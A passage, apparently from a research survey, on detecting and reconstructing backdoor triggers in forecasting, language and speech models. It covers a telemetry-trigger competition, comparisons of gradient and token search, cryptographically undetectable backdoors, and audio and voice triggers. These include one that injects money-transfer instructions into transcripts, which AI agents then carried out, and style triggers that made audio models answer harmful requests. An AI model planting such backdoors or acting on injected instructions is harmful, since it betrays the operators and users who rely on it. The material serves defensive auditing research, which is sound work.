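Marzetta's loss also measures echoing more cleanly than the baseline does. The baseline compares the forecast with the triggered telemetry, so it also counts ordinary differences between the last three days and the next three. Marzetta's loss removes those differences by subtracting the forecast for the same telemetry without δ.

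Even with a good loss, a search may not reach the trigger. Kotowski and colleagues call it an assumption that the winning loss has a low point near the planted trigger. There may be other low points elsewhere, so it matters where the search starts. The baseline started from zero and optimised each channel separately.

### The winning search, step by step

Marzetta's program first tries 35 ready-made shapes, including oscillations, straight lines, steps and square waves, on different combinations of channels. It adds each candidate at five nearby positions in the telemetry and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. Kotowski and Wilczyński had tried probing with predefined patterns in early experiments and rejected it as naive, partly because it assumes some knowledge of the trigger. Marzetta accepted that assumption, reasoning that because people had designed these triggers, they would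 probably be simple shapes that stood out on a plot and were about as large as the published example.

The program then makes small edits to the best candidate. There are 16 kinds of edit, such as stretching, tilting, smoothing or shifting it in time. These edits can correct the width of a roughly suitable square wave, but they can't produce an irregular shape.

Gradient descent adjusts each value of the candidate trigger individually. The program adds the candidate at random places in the clean telemetry and refines it for up to 600 passes. According to Kotowski and colleagues, the two best teams both found that searching over several positions made their answers much more accurate.

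The next step, fixed-point iteration, uses neither a gradient nor a loss. It depends on the echo. For the planted trigger T, the model's response is roughly T itself:

G(T) = f(X + T) − f(X) ≈ T

Mathematicians call a value that a function returns unchanged a fixed point of that function. To look for one, the program feeds the model a candidate, takes the response as the new candidate, and repeats:

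δ(new) = G( δ(old) )

If a candidate is slightly wrong, the model's response may be closer to the trigger, because the model was trained to produce the trigger's shape. If each pass halves the error, ten passes reduce it about a thousandfold, but if each pass enlarges the error, the candidate moves away from the trigger however close it started. The method works only when the trigger is an attracting fixed point and the candidate starts in its basin, the region from which repeated passes lead towards the trigger. The empty signal is also a fixed point, since G(0) = 0, so a candidate that starts outside the trigger's basin may shrink to nothing.

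Fixed-point iteration can correct errors caused by a badly chosen loss, which gradient descent can't do. Marzetta reported that it greatly improved some triggers, but that gradient descent was still needed to get close to the best answer. Fixed-point iteration, trying shapes and making edits all require only forecasts, so an auditor with only black-box access could run every part of the search except gradient descent.

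Finally, the program sets a channel to zero if all its values are below 0.005, a tenth of the amplitude of a typical simple trigger such as #18. All the top teams whose methods are known did something similar, and Kotowski and colleagues consider it one of the main steps that brought scores below 0.10. Part of the benefit comes from the scoring, because the errors from faint noise on two blank channels add up over 150 values.

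Some evidence also suggests that the choice of channels affects the search itself. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 backdoor defences to forecasting models in which an attacker had poisoned 30% of the channels. The one defence that reconstructs a trigger scored at best about 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit. They attribute this to searching all channels at once, which lets the clean channels dilute the gradient and produces a "smeared" trigger. Entrants in the competition could try every combination of channels because the models had only three, but this would be impossible with hundreds.

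### Evolving a trigger instead

The runner-up, a team from the Indian Institute of Technology Patna called ESA Sports, used an evolutionary search. It maintains a population of candidates, combines the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. ESA Sports started with 100 candidates built from pulses, sine waves, random noise and blank signals. Each candidate had three parts:

δ = shape × scale + shift

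with the multiplication and addition done sample by sample. The program could therefore change a candidate's size without disturbing its shape. To combine two parents, it joined the start of one shape to the end of the other, and averaged their scales and shifts.

Evolution alone is slow to find exact values, so in each of 50 generations the program also refined the best fifth of the candidates with five steps of gradient descent. At the end, it smoothed the best candidate and blanked its weak channels.

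The team's loss had twelve terms. Eight measured the mismatch between the candidate and its echo in different ways, including cosine distance, which compares the shapes of two signals and ignores their sizes. Three gave a small reward for amplitude up to a ceiling, which discouraged both extreme values and the empty signal. The last penalised sudden jumps between neighbouring samples.

This search took about an hour, a thirteenth of the time Marzetta's took, and its average error was 16% higher. An operator who has to check a model after every round of retraining might prefer the faster search. The popular notebook also used an evolutionary search, starting from 33 shapes. It took seven hours, missed four triggers and got eight others badly wrong. Gradient descent does not appear in the summary of its method, but the two evolutionary programs differed in so many other ways that their results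 don't show how much the gradient contributed.

The organisers had expected more varied methods. All seven of the top teams whose methods they could examine optimised a candidate trigger against the model's forecasts, and none relied on comparing the weights of the clean and poisoned models. Kotowski and colleagues don't know whether entrants ignored that approach or tried it and found it did not work well enough.

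### A random signal, a square wave, a shifted wavelet and a clean model

Trigger #19 is a random, rapid oscillation on one channel. The organisers included it to see whether a search could recover something that no person would guess. Marzetta and the third-placed team, Shotte, both reconstructed it closely, with a best error of 0.007. This is strong evidence that a search can recover triggers well outside its list of starting shapes. ESA Sports did poorly on this trigger, mainly because its final smoothing removed the rapid oscillation.

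Shotte's answer for #19 switched between exactly −0.05 and +0.05. It exaggerated some of the peaks but had none of the small wobbles in Marzetta's version, so it scored slightly better. Most of Shotte's other reconstructions also stayed within ±0.05, which was a good guess for many triggers but not for #31.

Trigger #31, a square wave of fairly high amplitude on two channels, was the hardest to reconstruct. Marzetta's answer was the best, with an error of 0.043. It had the right timing and height on both channels but slightly rounded corners. Shotte found the square shape and the timing but made the wave far too small. ESA Sports had the period and height roughly right, but its wave looked like a sine wave. An engineer would probably interpret a sine wave differently from a square wave, which looks like equipment switching on and off, so an error introduced by smoothing could mislead an investigation.

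Trigger #20 is a Morlet wavelet, a short burst of waves that swells and fades, and it is close to zero at both ends of its 75 steps. All three top teams found the burst, but none placed it exactly in the middle of the window. The difficulty came partly from the poisoned model, which Kotowski and colleagues explain responds in much the same way if the burst arrives slightly early or late. The loss therefore has several almost equally good low points, one for each small shift, and an optimiser may settle in any of them.

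Such a shift greatly worsens the error score. If a wave moves by half a cycle, its peaks line up with the original's troughs, even though its shape is correct and it still activates the backdoor. The ambiguity would be worse for a short spike, so the organisers tried to avoid triggers of that kind, but they kept about ten with a milder version of the problem. In a real audit, a small timing error would rarely matter to an engineer who wanted to identify the pattern. But the ambiguity means that the model's responses may not contain enough information to recover the planted trigger exactly, however good the search is.

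Trigger #37 is blank because it belongs to the model that the organisers fine-tuned on clean data. They included this model to test whether a search would report a trigger where none existed. They set R to a billionth for it, so almost any non-zero value counted as completely wrong. Even so, 170 teams got it exactly right. Notes in their code suggest that many of them were puzzled by this model. Marzetta's program stopped optimising, while ESA Sports set the answer to zero by hand after the search repeatedly failed to converge.

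A single clean model gives very little evidence about false alarms. A method that reported a nonexistent trigger in half of all clean models would still have an even chance of passing, and a team that submitted a blank answer for every model would have passed. The result for ESA Sports also depended on a person noticing that something was odd.

### What a real audit would lack

The search space was small because entrants knew the trigger's length. Marzetta's program took about 17 minutes per model. If an auditor had to repeat it for every combination of 20 possible lengths and 20 possible delays before the echo, one model would take almost five days. A more efficient search could share work between these runs, but Kotowski and colleagues say that the leading methods scale poorly when the length is unknown or the delay varies.

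Knowing that the payload was an echo helped even more. The baseline, both leading losses and fixed-point iteration all rely on the echo. If the trigger were instead a brief dip in voltage and the payload a forecast of rising temperature, the response would not resemble the trigger, so the winning loss would rate the true trigger badly. Fixed-point iteration would replace the dip with a rise in temperature, which might not activate anything.

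Published attacks on forecasters already work this way. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, and in all four the attacker chooses the false forecast separately from the trigger. One also varies the delay between the trigger and its effect, and two generate a different trigger to suit each stretch of data. Those two have no single trigger to reconstruct, so an auditor would have to recover the rule that generates the triggers. Du and colleagues attempt something like this for images by training a small network to produce the change for each picture, and report success against triggers that vary from picture to picture.

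Most of the competition's triggers were simple shapes, and entrants had an example that showed roughly how large they were. Each poisoned model contained only one trigger. Entrants could submit up to three answers a day and see their average error on 15 of the triggers, which let them tune their methods against the true triggers. An auditor gets no such feedback and can only check whether a candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour.

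The clean reference model seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Both leading losses use only the suspect model, run with and without the candidate trigger, so an auditor could compute them without a reference. A clean model would help in judging the result. Forecasters are meant to carry patterns forward, so a sound one might also repeat part of an unfamiliar signal. If the clean model repeats it just as strongly, the behaviour did not come from the fine-tuning.

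Kotowski and colleagues recommend that future contests use several triggers per model, varying delays, and attacks from the research literature. The third contest in the series took up a different problem, repairing poisoned object-detection models. The organisers planned to announce its winners at a 2026 meeting called EASi.

An auditor who has the training data can avoid searching for the trigger. Obioma and colleagues start from the fact that a forecaster trained to minimise squared error learns the average of what followed similar inputs in its training data. To teach it a false forecast, an attacker must therefore change what follows the trigger, and the changes must have something in common, because the model would learn nothing from changes that averaged out to zero. The attacker can still vary the trigger freely.

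SafeTime looks for movements that are unusual for the time of day and checks whether they recur more than the readings at the same hour on other days. It must compare by hour because much ordinary data repeats itself. In electricity data, the correlation between one day's readings and the next day's was as high as 0.978, compared with 1.000 for the planted patterns. SafeTime then replaces the suspicious channels' values with estimates from the other channels, and the operator trains the model on the repaired data.

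The method identified 99.8% of the poisoned channels across the four attacks. For BackTime, the best-known attack, the average gap between the attack's success rate with and without the trigger fell from 0.644 to 0.013. An attacker who knew the method and tested each poison against it in advance escaped detection on only one of 352 channels.

SafeTime doesn't reconstruct the trigger, so an engineer would learn which channels someone had altered and when, but not which part of the input activates the backdoor. The repair assumes that most channels are clean, but 16 of the 44 triggers planted in the competition affected two or all three channels, which would leave too little clean data to work from. SafeTime also needs the poisoned training data, which entrants did not have.

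## Why searching real numbers is easier than searching tokens in some ways and harder in others

The telemetry searches used a gradient to adjust 225 numbers at once, which is impossible with a five-token phrase. This helps only if the model responds measurably to signals that are still some distance from the trigger. The two searches differ in five ways.

| | Five tokens | 225 telemetry values |
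|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | About 3 × 10^23 | About 10^293, at 20 levels per value |
| Gradient | Estimates the effect of single swaps, often badly | Adjusts all the values at once, if the response is large enough to measure |
| Tolerance around the trigger | Part of the phrase often works; a synonym may not | Depends on the width of the basin |
| Checking a candidate | A person can type it exactly and read it | An engineer has to judge whether it could occur |
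| Prior knowledge | Ordinary phrases, leaked training text | Simple shapes, physical limits |

### Counting candidates

The small language model in most of Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so the number of possible five-token triggers is

49,152^5 ≈ 3 × 10^23

A computer that tested a million possible triggers every second would need about nine billion years to try them all. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider a search over the whole vocabulary of a modern model infeasible.

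A trigger in the space agency's competition has 225 values. If an auditor allows each value only 20 levels, the number of candidates is

20^225 ≈ 10^293

By this count, the telemetry search is more than 10^269 times harder, yet the winning program took about 17 minutes per model.

The count is misleading because the program did not try candidates one by one. A single backward pass through the model gives the slope of the loss for all 225 values, and the optimiser then moves them together. Measuring the same slopes by trial and error would take 226 runs of the model, one with the original signal and one with each value nudged in turn. GCG, by contrast, changes one token at a time and has to test each shortlisted swap.

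The number of possible triggers can also overstate how hard it is to search text. If each correct token made the payload a little more likely, whatever the other four tokens were, an auditor could find the trigger one position at a time, in at most 5 × 49,152 = 245,760 runs. Backdoors that respond to part of their trigger come close to meeting this condition. If the model responded only to all five tokens together, wrong phrases would give no clue about which tokens were correct, and the auditor would have to search all 3 × 10^23 candidates. A search over signals also needs partly correct guesses to produce a partial response.

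### The width of the basin

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the trigger t and the candidate x each consist of 225 values between 0 and 1, so that both are points in a 225-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The distance d between them is given by

d² = Σ ( x(i) − t(i) )²

Suppose the backdoor's response to x is

exp( −d² / 2w² )

The response is 1 at the trigger and fades with distance, and w sets the width of the basin. The gradient points straight at the trigger from everywhere in the cube, so in theory a search could start anywhere.

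Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. Over 225 values this adds up to 37.5, so two random points are typically about √37.5 ≈ 6.1 apart. With w = 0.5, the response at a random starting point is exp(−75), or about 3 × 10^−33. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so if the model adds this response to an ordinary output of around 1, rounding erases it and the optimiser has no signal to follow.

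A typical error in one value alone would reduce the response to about 72% of its maximum, but the formula multiplies 225 such factors together, so the response at a random start is nearly zero. If the model averaged the factors instead, that response would be about 0.76 and the gradient would be useful from the first step.

The outcome changes completely with w. The error in the right-hand column below is the root-mean-square difference between the candidate's values and the trigger's, which is about 0.41 for a random guess.

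| Basin width w | Response at a random start | Error per value at which the response reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 × 10^−33 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 7 × 10^−9 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

The inputs are continuous in all four rows, but a gradient search can start almost anywhere when w = 3 and can hardly start when w = 0.5. Repeated random starts don't help in this narrow case, because fewer than one random point in 10^86 has an error as low as 0.10. Starting from the centre of the cube shortens the distance to about 4.3 and raises the response to 5 × 10^−17, still far too small to measure.

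Prior knowledge helps more. If the auditor knows which one of the three channels carries the trigger, only 75 values remain and the starting response rises to about 10^−11. Knowing the trigger's likely shapes helps even more. Marzetta's winning program had 35 ready-made shapes. Three channels can be combined in seven ways, so trying every shape on every combination means testing only 245 candidates, one of which may already lie inside the basin.

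Real networks are less tidy than this formula because their responses can fade slowly in some directions and quickly in others. Marzetta's program recovered a random oscillation that looked like none of its starting shapes, so that model presumably responded to signals well away from its trigger. An auditor can't count on this with an unfamiliar model, and if the search fails, the auditor can't tell whether the basin is narrow or there is no backdoor.

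### Images and text in 2023

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) give the best-known comparison of the two kinds of search. They looked for any input that would make a chat model produce toxic language, not for planted triggers.

For text, they tried two existing optimisation methods and let each change up to 30 tokens. On Vicuna, a model trained against such output, the better method succeeded at most 8% of the time. To find out whether the model was robust or the search was weak, they built test cases on an older model, GPT-2, for which a brute-force search had already found a solution. The better method solved only 11% of these, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, which showed that the search was weak.

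Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text, starting from random pixels and following the gradient for at most 500 steps. The attack succeeded every time on all four models. They attributed the difference to pixels being nearly continuous, and conjectured that a better text search would also succeed.

GCG confirmed the conjecture later that year. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that it broke aligned language models and that its attacks also worked on commercial systems. Images still seem somewhat easier to attack than text. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina et al., 2025) reports that a single optimised image succeeded up to 93% of the time on some models and did better than text-only prompts designed to work on many requests. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*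 (2026) still attributes the ease of attacking images to smooth gradients over pixels.

But continuity can't be the whole explanation. Of the four image models, LLaVA needed changes at most about a third as large as those the next most vulnerable model needed, even though all four had equally continuous inputs. Another survey, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), points to the high dimension of images. More pixels mean more candidate inputs, but also more ways to push the output in the desired direction, so more inputs work.

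An auditor who wants to reconstruct a trigger can find a working input near every starting point, but endlessly many of these inputs are false leads that work without being the hidden trigger.

### Checking a candidate

If a search of a language model returns "Quartz ledger:", the auditor can type exactly that phrase, see whether the model's behaviour changes, and notice that nobody would normally start a question this way. A waveform returned by a search of a sensor model is harder to judge because its values will never match the planted ones exactly. The auditor has to decide how close a match has to be, and an engineer has to say whether the sensor could produce that waveform.

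Khilar suggests that training a model on one text trigger probably makes similar phrases work as well, in which case the model may not contain enough information to identify the original. Khilar therefore calls the method's output a "trigger-equivalent token". An auditor could still use a computer to test all 245,755 variants of a five-token phrase that differ from it by one token. Testing every close variant of a signal of 225 real values is impossible, because there are infinitely many.

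Physical limits can help rule out candidate triggers. A joint can't turn past its stops, and a large fuel tank can't cool by 50 degrees in a second. These limits apply only to an attacker who has to go through the sensor. Kotowski and colleagues note that attackers could also intercept spacecraft data in transit or alter it on a server, where they can write any values.

### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

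Cryptographers have designed backdoors that provide no signal to guide a search for the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two types.

One backdoor relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a message and part as a signature, and a valid signature overrides the normal output. In a bank's loan classifier, for example, the trigger could sit in the least significant digits of the requested amount. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which this model differs from the original, although an auditor who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. In the simple model above, the basin has no width, because a signature with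 one wrong digit is as invalid as a random one.

This proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, so an auditor with a recording of an incident would have only that one trigger.

The other type is harder to detect but easier to copy. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives the standard definition, under which a backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from clean ones, even with the full architecture and weights. Goldwasser and colleagues built such backdoors for certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.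 The proof for one version assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

Khilar points out that such proofs also rule out finding the trigger, because an auditor who found a working trigger could use it to detect the backdoor. In this construction, however, the trigger is a fixed pattern added to any input. Anyone who has both a triggered input and the original can subtract the original to recover the pattern and reuse it.

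In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of guarantee to pre-trained image networks, provided the clean model used for comparison also has random noise added to its weights.

### When whole numbers are harder than real ones

A digital sensor's converter turns each reading into a whole number within a limited range, so the readings are not truly continuous. In at least one problem, this makes the search far harder.

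*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies random matrices that compress n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The task is to find an input, not all zeros, that the matrix shrinks to almost nothing. This is easy with real numbers because there are more unknowns than equations, so an exact solution always exists and ordinary algebra can find it. Limiting the size of the real numbers makes no difference, because any solution can be scaled down. Requiring whole numbers makes little difference if they can be arbitrarily large. The problem becomes hard only when the inputs must be whole numbers between −B and B.

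If n = 100, m = 10 and B = 1, then, ignoring constant factors, some input shrinks to about 1/59,000 of the expected length, but the best efficient algorithm only finds inputs that shrink to about a third of it. The paper proves that, for a wide range of settings, no efficient algorithm can close this gap if the standard lattice assumptions hold.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) uses this gap to build a backdoor for deeper networks. The attacker chooses the random first layer so that it almost cancels a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. Adding the pattern to any input then produces a different input with almost the same output, which could make a security system miss something. The backdoor does not trigger a specific action, such as driving at a person.

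The guarantee is statistical, so even unlimited computing power would give an auditor only a slight advantage in telling a backdoored network from a clean one. It requires three things:

- The first layer is a random compressing matrix that stays fixed during training.
- The later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

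In a small test with n = 100 and m = 10, the first layer reduced the secret pattern to a length of 1.6 × 10^−10. The best pattern that three search algorithms found without the secret had a length of 0.03.

An auditor's remaining advantage shrinks roughly with the square root of m/n. For the network the researchers trained on pictures of clothing, this estimate is 0.57 on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinguishable, so the theorem guarantees little at that size. The researchers left the exact figure for future work.

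They also report that, in the lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that are more effective than the planted one. A search could therefore show that such a model is dangerous without showing whether anyone tampered with it.

A typical telemetry model or robot policy doesn't meet these conditions. Kotowski and colleagues, for instance, poisoned the competition's models by fine-tuning all the weights, so no random layer stayed fixed. But a supplier who controls a network's design could choose a design that meets them.

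### What an attacker can teach, an auditor can learn

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that these results don't extend to the most common kind of attack, in which the attacker only supplies poisoned training examples. Call the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger V. The attacker labels a set of examples S according to V, and training turns them into a model that produces the payload when V says it should. Kaneko defines

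h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S produces the payload on x, and 0 otherwise

This h is a learned copy of V, and it is wrong no more often than the backdoor misfires. An auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good copy. If V is too hard to learn from examples, training can't install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models by fine-tuning them on lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. Under the other rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides scored about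 50% on new lists, no better than chance. The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, but only by memorising them.

Both rules had a secret key, so secrecy alone did not protect the backdoor. The argument covers the contractor in the warehouse, who only added recordings that pair a warble with bad driving. It doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers or tailor the training inputs to a secret key. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a method the theorem doesn't cover.

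The theorem assumes that the auditor already has a representative set of labelled triggered inputs, which is what a trigger search is trying to find. Kaneko tried to supply these examples with an existing search method, PICCOLO, on backdoors that required several strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the auditor needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the auditor needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed. A fleet operator who had recorded sensor data from several incidents could use Kaneko's result to learn what triggers the robots' backdoor, but an operator who had not yet had an incident would have no examples to learn from.

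### Whether sensor noise would destroy a finely hidden trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The operator runs the model several times on each input, adding random noise each time, and averages the outputs. The trigger has almost no effect on the average if the noise is much larger than the trigger, but the defence offers no guarantee against a trigger much larger than the noise. More noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which add redundancy, would let the signature backdoor withstand noise well below the size of its trigger.

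Real sensors add noise, and analog-to-digital converters round every reading. Experiments have not yet tested how this affects a trigger hidden in fine numerical detail, so any answer rests on reasoning alone.

Noise would probably break a trigger that requires exact values. Suppose the trigger needs the last binary digit of all 225 readings to be right. Even if noise left each digit correct 99% of the time, all 225 would be correct only about one time in ten. If noise made the last digits random, the chance would be about 1 in 10^68.

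Averaging also removes fine detail. Each ten-minute step in the competition's telemetry is the average of roughly 20 raw readings, taken about 30 seconds apart. A pattern that alternated from one raw reading to the next would have largely vanished. The organisers added their triggers after the averaging, so the contest did not test how averaging affects them.

None of this stops an attacker who changes the data after the sensor has digitised it, since the model then receives the exact values the attacker chose. The operator would have to add noise or round the values more coarsely just before they reach the model, and accept some loss of accuracy.

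A trigger that has to work in the field must also tolerate noise, so its basin can't be too narrow, which should help a search. In the simple model with w = 0.5, noise of 1% of the range on every value moves the signal a distance of about 0.15 and leaves the response at 0.96. Noise of 5% cuts the response to about 0.32, and noise of 10% cuts it to about 0.01. Rounding to 20 levels leaves the response at about 0.90.

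This gives an auditor only limited help. A trigger needs a basin width of only about 0.13 to keep half its response when there is 1% noise, but the width must be about 2 for a gradient search from a random start to get even a 1% response. A trigger with a width between these would work on a real robot, but a search that started without a good guess at its shape would miss it.

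## Searching audio and lidar inputs

A trigger in the space agency's competition had 225 values. A microphone sampled at 16 kHz, a common rate for speech models, produces 16,000 values per second, so a two-second warble has 32,000. In the simple model of a basin, two random signals of that length are typically about 73 apart, compared with 6.1 for signals of 225 values, so the basin must be about twelve times as wide for a random starting point to produce the same response. A lidar scan of a street has around 100,000 points, each with three coordinates and a brightness. Auditors therefore need a more compact description of the trigger, and their choice of description limits which triggers the search can find.

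### Waveform or spectrogram

Sound is a rapid change in air pressure. A microphone turns it into a voltage, and the electronics measure that voltage at regular intervals. The resulting list of samples is the waveform. Some models read it directly, while others first convert it to a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency at each moment. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, write the conversion as an integral. For samples it becomes a sum:

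X(t, f) = Σ w(t − τ) · x(τ) · e^(−2πi f τ)

Here x(τ) is the sample at time τ, and w is a window that is zero except close to t. The last factor is a wave of frequency f, so the size of the complex number X gives the strength of that frequency in the sound around time t. The angle of X gives the phase, meaning where the wave is in its cycle. Many speech models discard the phase.

It is often better to search for a trigger in the spectrogram than in the waveform. Xin and Lv point out that speech fills only a small part of the spectrogram and that triggers tend to lie in other frequency bands, so the two overlap less. Small timing errors also matter less, because a half-cycle shift ruins a sample-by-sample match but barely changes the spectrogram's magnitudes.

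Searching spectrograms directly is difficult because most of them don't correspond to any sound. Suppose each window covers 400 samples and starts 160 samples after the previous one, which is typical for speech. One second of audio, or 16,000 samples, then gives 98 windows with 201 frequencies each, for a total of 19,698 strengths. Neighbouring windows share 240 samples, so their strengths must be consistent. A search that adjusts each strength separately will usually break that consistency and return a pattern that no loudspeaker could play. Many models merge the frequencies into about 80 bands, which reduces the count to 7,840, but the overlap still rules out many combinations.

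An auditor can ensure that every candidate is a real sound by searching over the waveform and treating the conversion to a spectrogram as the model's first layer. The conversion consists of sums and products, so the gradient passes back through it to the audio samples. However, this makes the search larger. Alternatively, the auditor can search over the spectrogram, convert the best candidate to the nearest real sound and test that sound on the model. If the payload disappears, the candidate was not a usable trigger.

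It may be worth searching for triggers in both the waveform and the spectrogram. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) attributes the failures of earlier trigger searches to ignoring the space in which the attacker designed the trigger. A click is simple as a waveform but spreads across every frequency in a spectrogram, whereas a steady hum is simpler as a spectrogram, where it is a single line instead of thousands of oscillating values.

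Audio language models, which answer spoken questions, commonly convert the waveform into discrete acoustic tokens, as *Hidden in the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes. This conversion blocks the gradient, but it also gives the auditor a finite vocabulary, so token-swapping methods such as GCG could apply. As with spectrograms, the result may be unplayable, because a string of tokens may not match any sound.

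### Kinds of audio trigger

The number of values to find depends far more on the type of trigger than on its length.

| Trigger | What the search varies | Values to find |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tone | Pitch, loudness, length, start | 4 |
| Arbitrary sound | Every sample | 16,000 per second |
| Everyday sound from a library | Which recording, and how loud | 2 |
| Speaking rate | One speed factor | 1 |
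| A room's echo | The echo's shape | Thousands |
| A person's voice | Which voice | 1, if the library includes it |

With 20 settings for each of a tone's four parameters, there are 160,000 candidates, few enough to try without a gradient. Inaudible tones can be even easier to handle. *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas and Conti, 2021) used ultrasound to trigger speech recognisers with up to 100% success, and also activated the backdoor in an Android app by playing the sound aloud. But a digital recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate. A model that receives audio sampled at 16 kHz gets nothing above 8 kHz, so an auditor can exclude ultrasonic triggers unless distortion in the microphone shifts them into the audible range.

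Everyday sounds are harder to search for because they can have any waveform. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, put backdoors into two general-purpose speech models that developers adapt to their own tasks. The triggers were a siren, a dog's bark, a flute and an oboe. With the siren added digitally, a backdoored speech recogniser got 99.9% of words wrong, compared with 11.5% without it. A clean model got 13.8% wrong with the siren, so the sound itself had little effect.

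The trigger worked wherever it fell in the recording, so a search doesn't have to find its start time. An auditor could also begin with a library of everyday sounds, much as Marzetta began with 35 ready-made shapes. This would work best if the backdoor responds to sirens in general and not only to the one used in training.

This shortcut fails when the trigger is a sequence of sounds. In another of Yun and colleagues' models, the trigger was a beep followed by a bark. The full sequence raised the word error rate from 11.4% to 81.9%, but the beep alone gave 11.9%, the bark alone 14.9% and the reverse order 12.5%. The clean model did worse than the backdoored one on the bark alone, at 18.6%. An auditor who tests each sound separately would therefore see no sign of the trigger, at least in the output. A library of 1,000 sounds has 999,000 ordered pairs, and varying the gap between the sounds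 adds more combinations to test.

Yun and colleagues rejected several existing defences as unsuitable because they look for a target class, which this backdoor doesn't have. The backdoor instead pushes the model's internal representation towards one fixed list of numbers, whatever the person said. An auditor with the weights might be able to use this by searching for a sound that makes different recordings produce similar internal representations, as Du and colleagues did with pictures and *Patronus* does with text, though the attacker may have altered any of the model's layers.

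Triggers based on speaking style require a different kind of search. Lin and colleagues trained audio language models to answer harmful requests when the speech had a certain speed, accent, emotion, volume or background noise. Speed and emotion triggers worked more than 95% of the time, even when only 3% of the training examples contained them, while volume barely worked. A search for one added waveform can't find the speed trigger, because speeding up two recordings changes their samples in different ways. Searching over speed instead means varying only one number.

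### A voice as the trigger

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used a particular person's natural voice as the trigger, so the attacker never has to play a sound. They trained speech recognisers to replace whatever the actor Judi Dench said with a fixed phrase. On recordings from sessions not used in training, this worked 90.2% of the time with Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Parakeet. Other speakers activated the backdoor in 1.7% and 0% of clips, respectively. In another experiment, the backdoor added an instruction to transfer money, which AI agents reading the transcript often carried out.

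An auditor can search for a voice trigger by playing the model many voices, but how well this works depends on whether voices similar to the trigger sometimes activate the backdoor. When Naomi Watts's voice was the trigger for a backdoor in Whisper-medium, clips from the 16 most similar speakers activated it 10.9% of the time, and ten of the 16 did so at least once. An auditor could start from those voices and look for closer ones. When the trigger was Michael Sheen's voice, similar voices almost never activated the backdoor, so the search would need a recording of Sheen or a good imitation. For the warehouse robot, the auditor could at least test the voices of everyone who will give it orders.

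Ordinary testing would have exposed some of these backdoors without a search. The audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni 7B produced the payload for 92.4% of the target's clips, but also for 19.5% of clean recordings in a standard speech benchmark. The smaller 3B version produced it for 26.1% of the clean recordings.

### Audio defences detect triggers but do not reconstruct them

There appears to be no published defence that reconstructs an audio trigger, and so no detection or false-positive rates for this approach. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes existing audio defences as adaptations of image defences that mostly examine data rather than models. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider the field still in its infancy.

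*STEP* checks individual recordings as they reach the model and needs only the model's chosen label. It alters each recording in two ways and checks whether the label changes. The first is a mild distortion that preserves the recording's meaning. The label should stay the same, but it may change if the distortion damages a fragile trigger. The second mixes in other sounds to destroy the meaning, which should change the label unless a robust trigger is present. The detector learns from clean recordings how labels normally respond, then flags recordings whose labels are unusually unstable under mild distortion or unusually stable under mixing.

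The detector's equal error rate averaged 4.54% across seven attacks. This is the error rate when the detector is set so that the percentage of triggered recordings it misses equals the percentage of clean recordings it flags.

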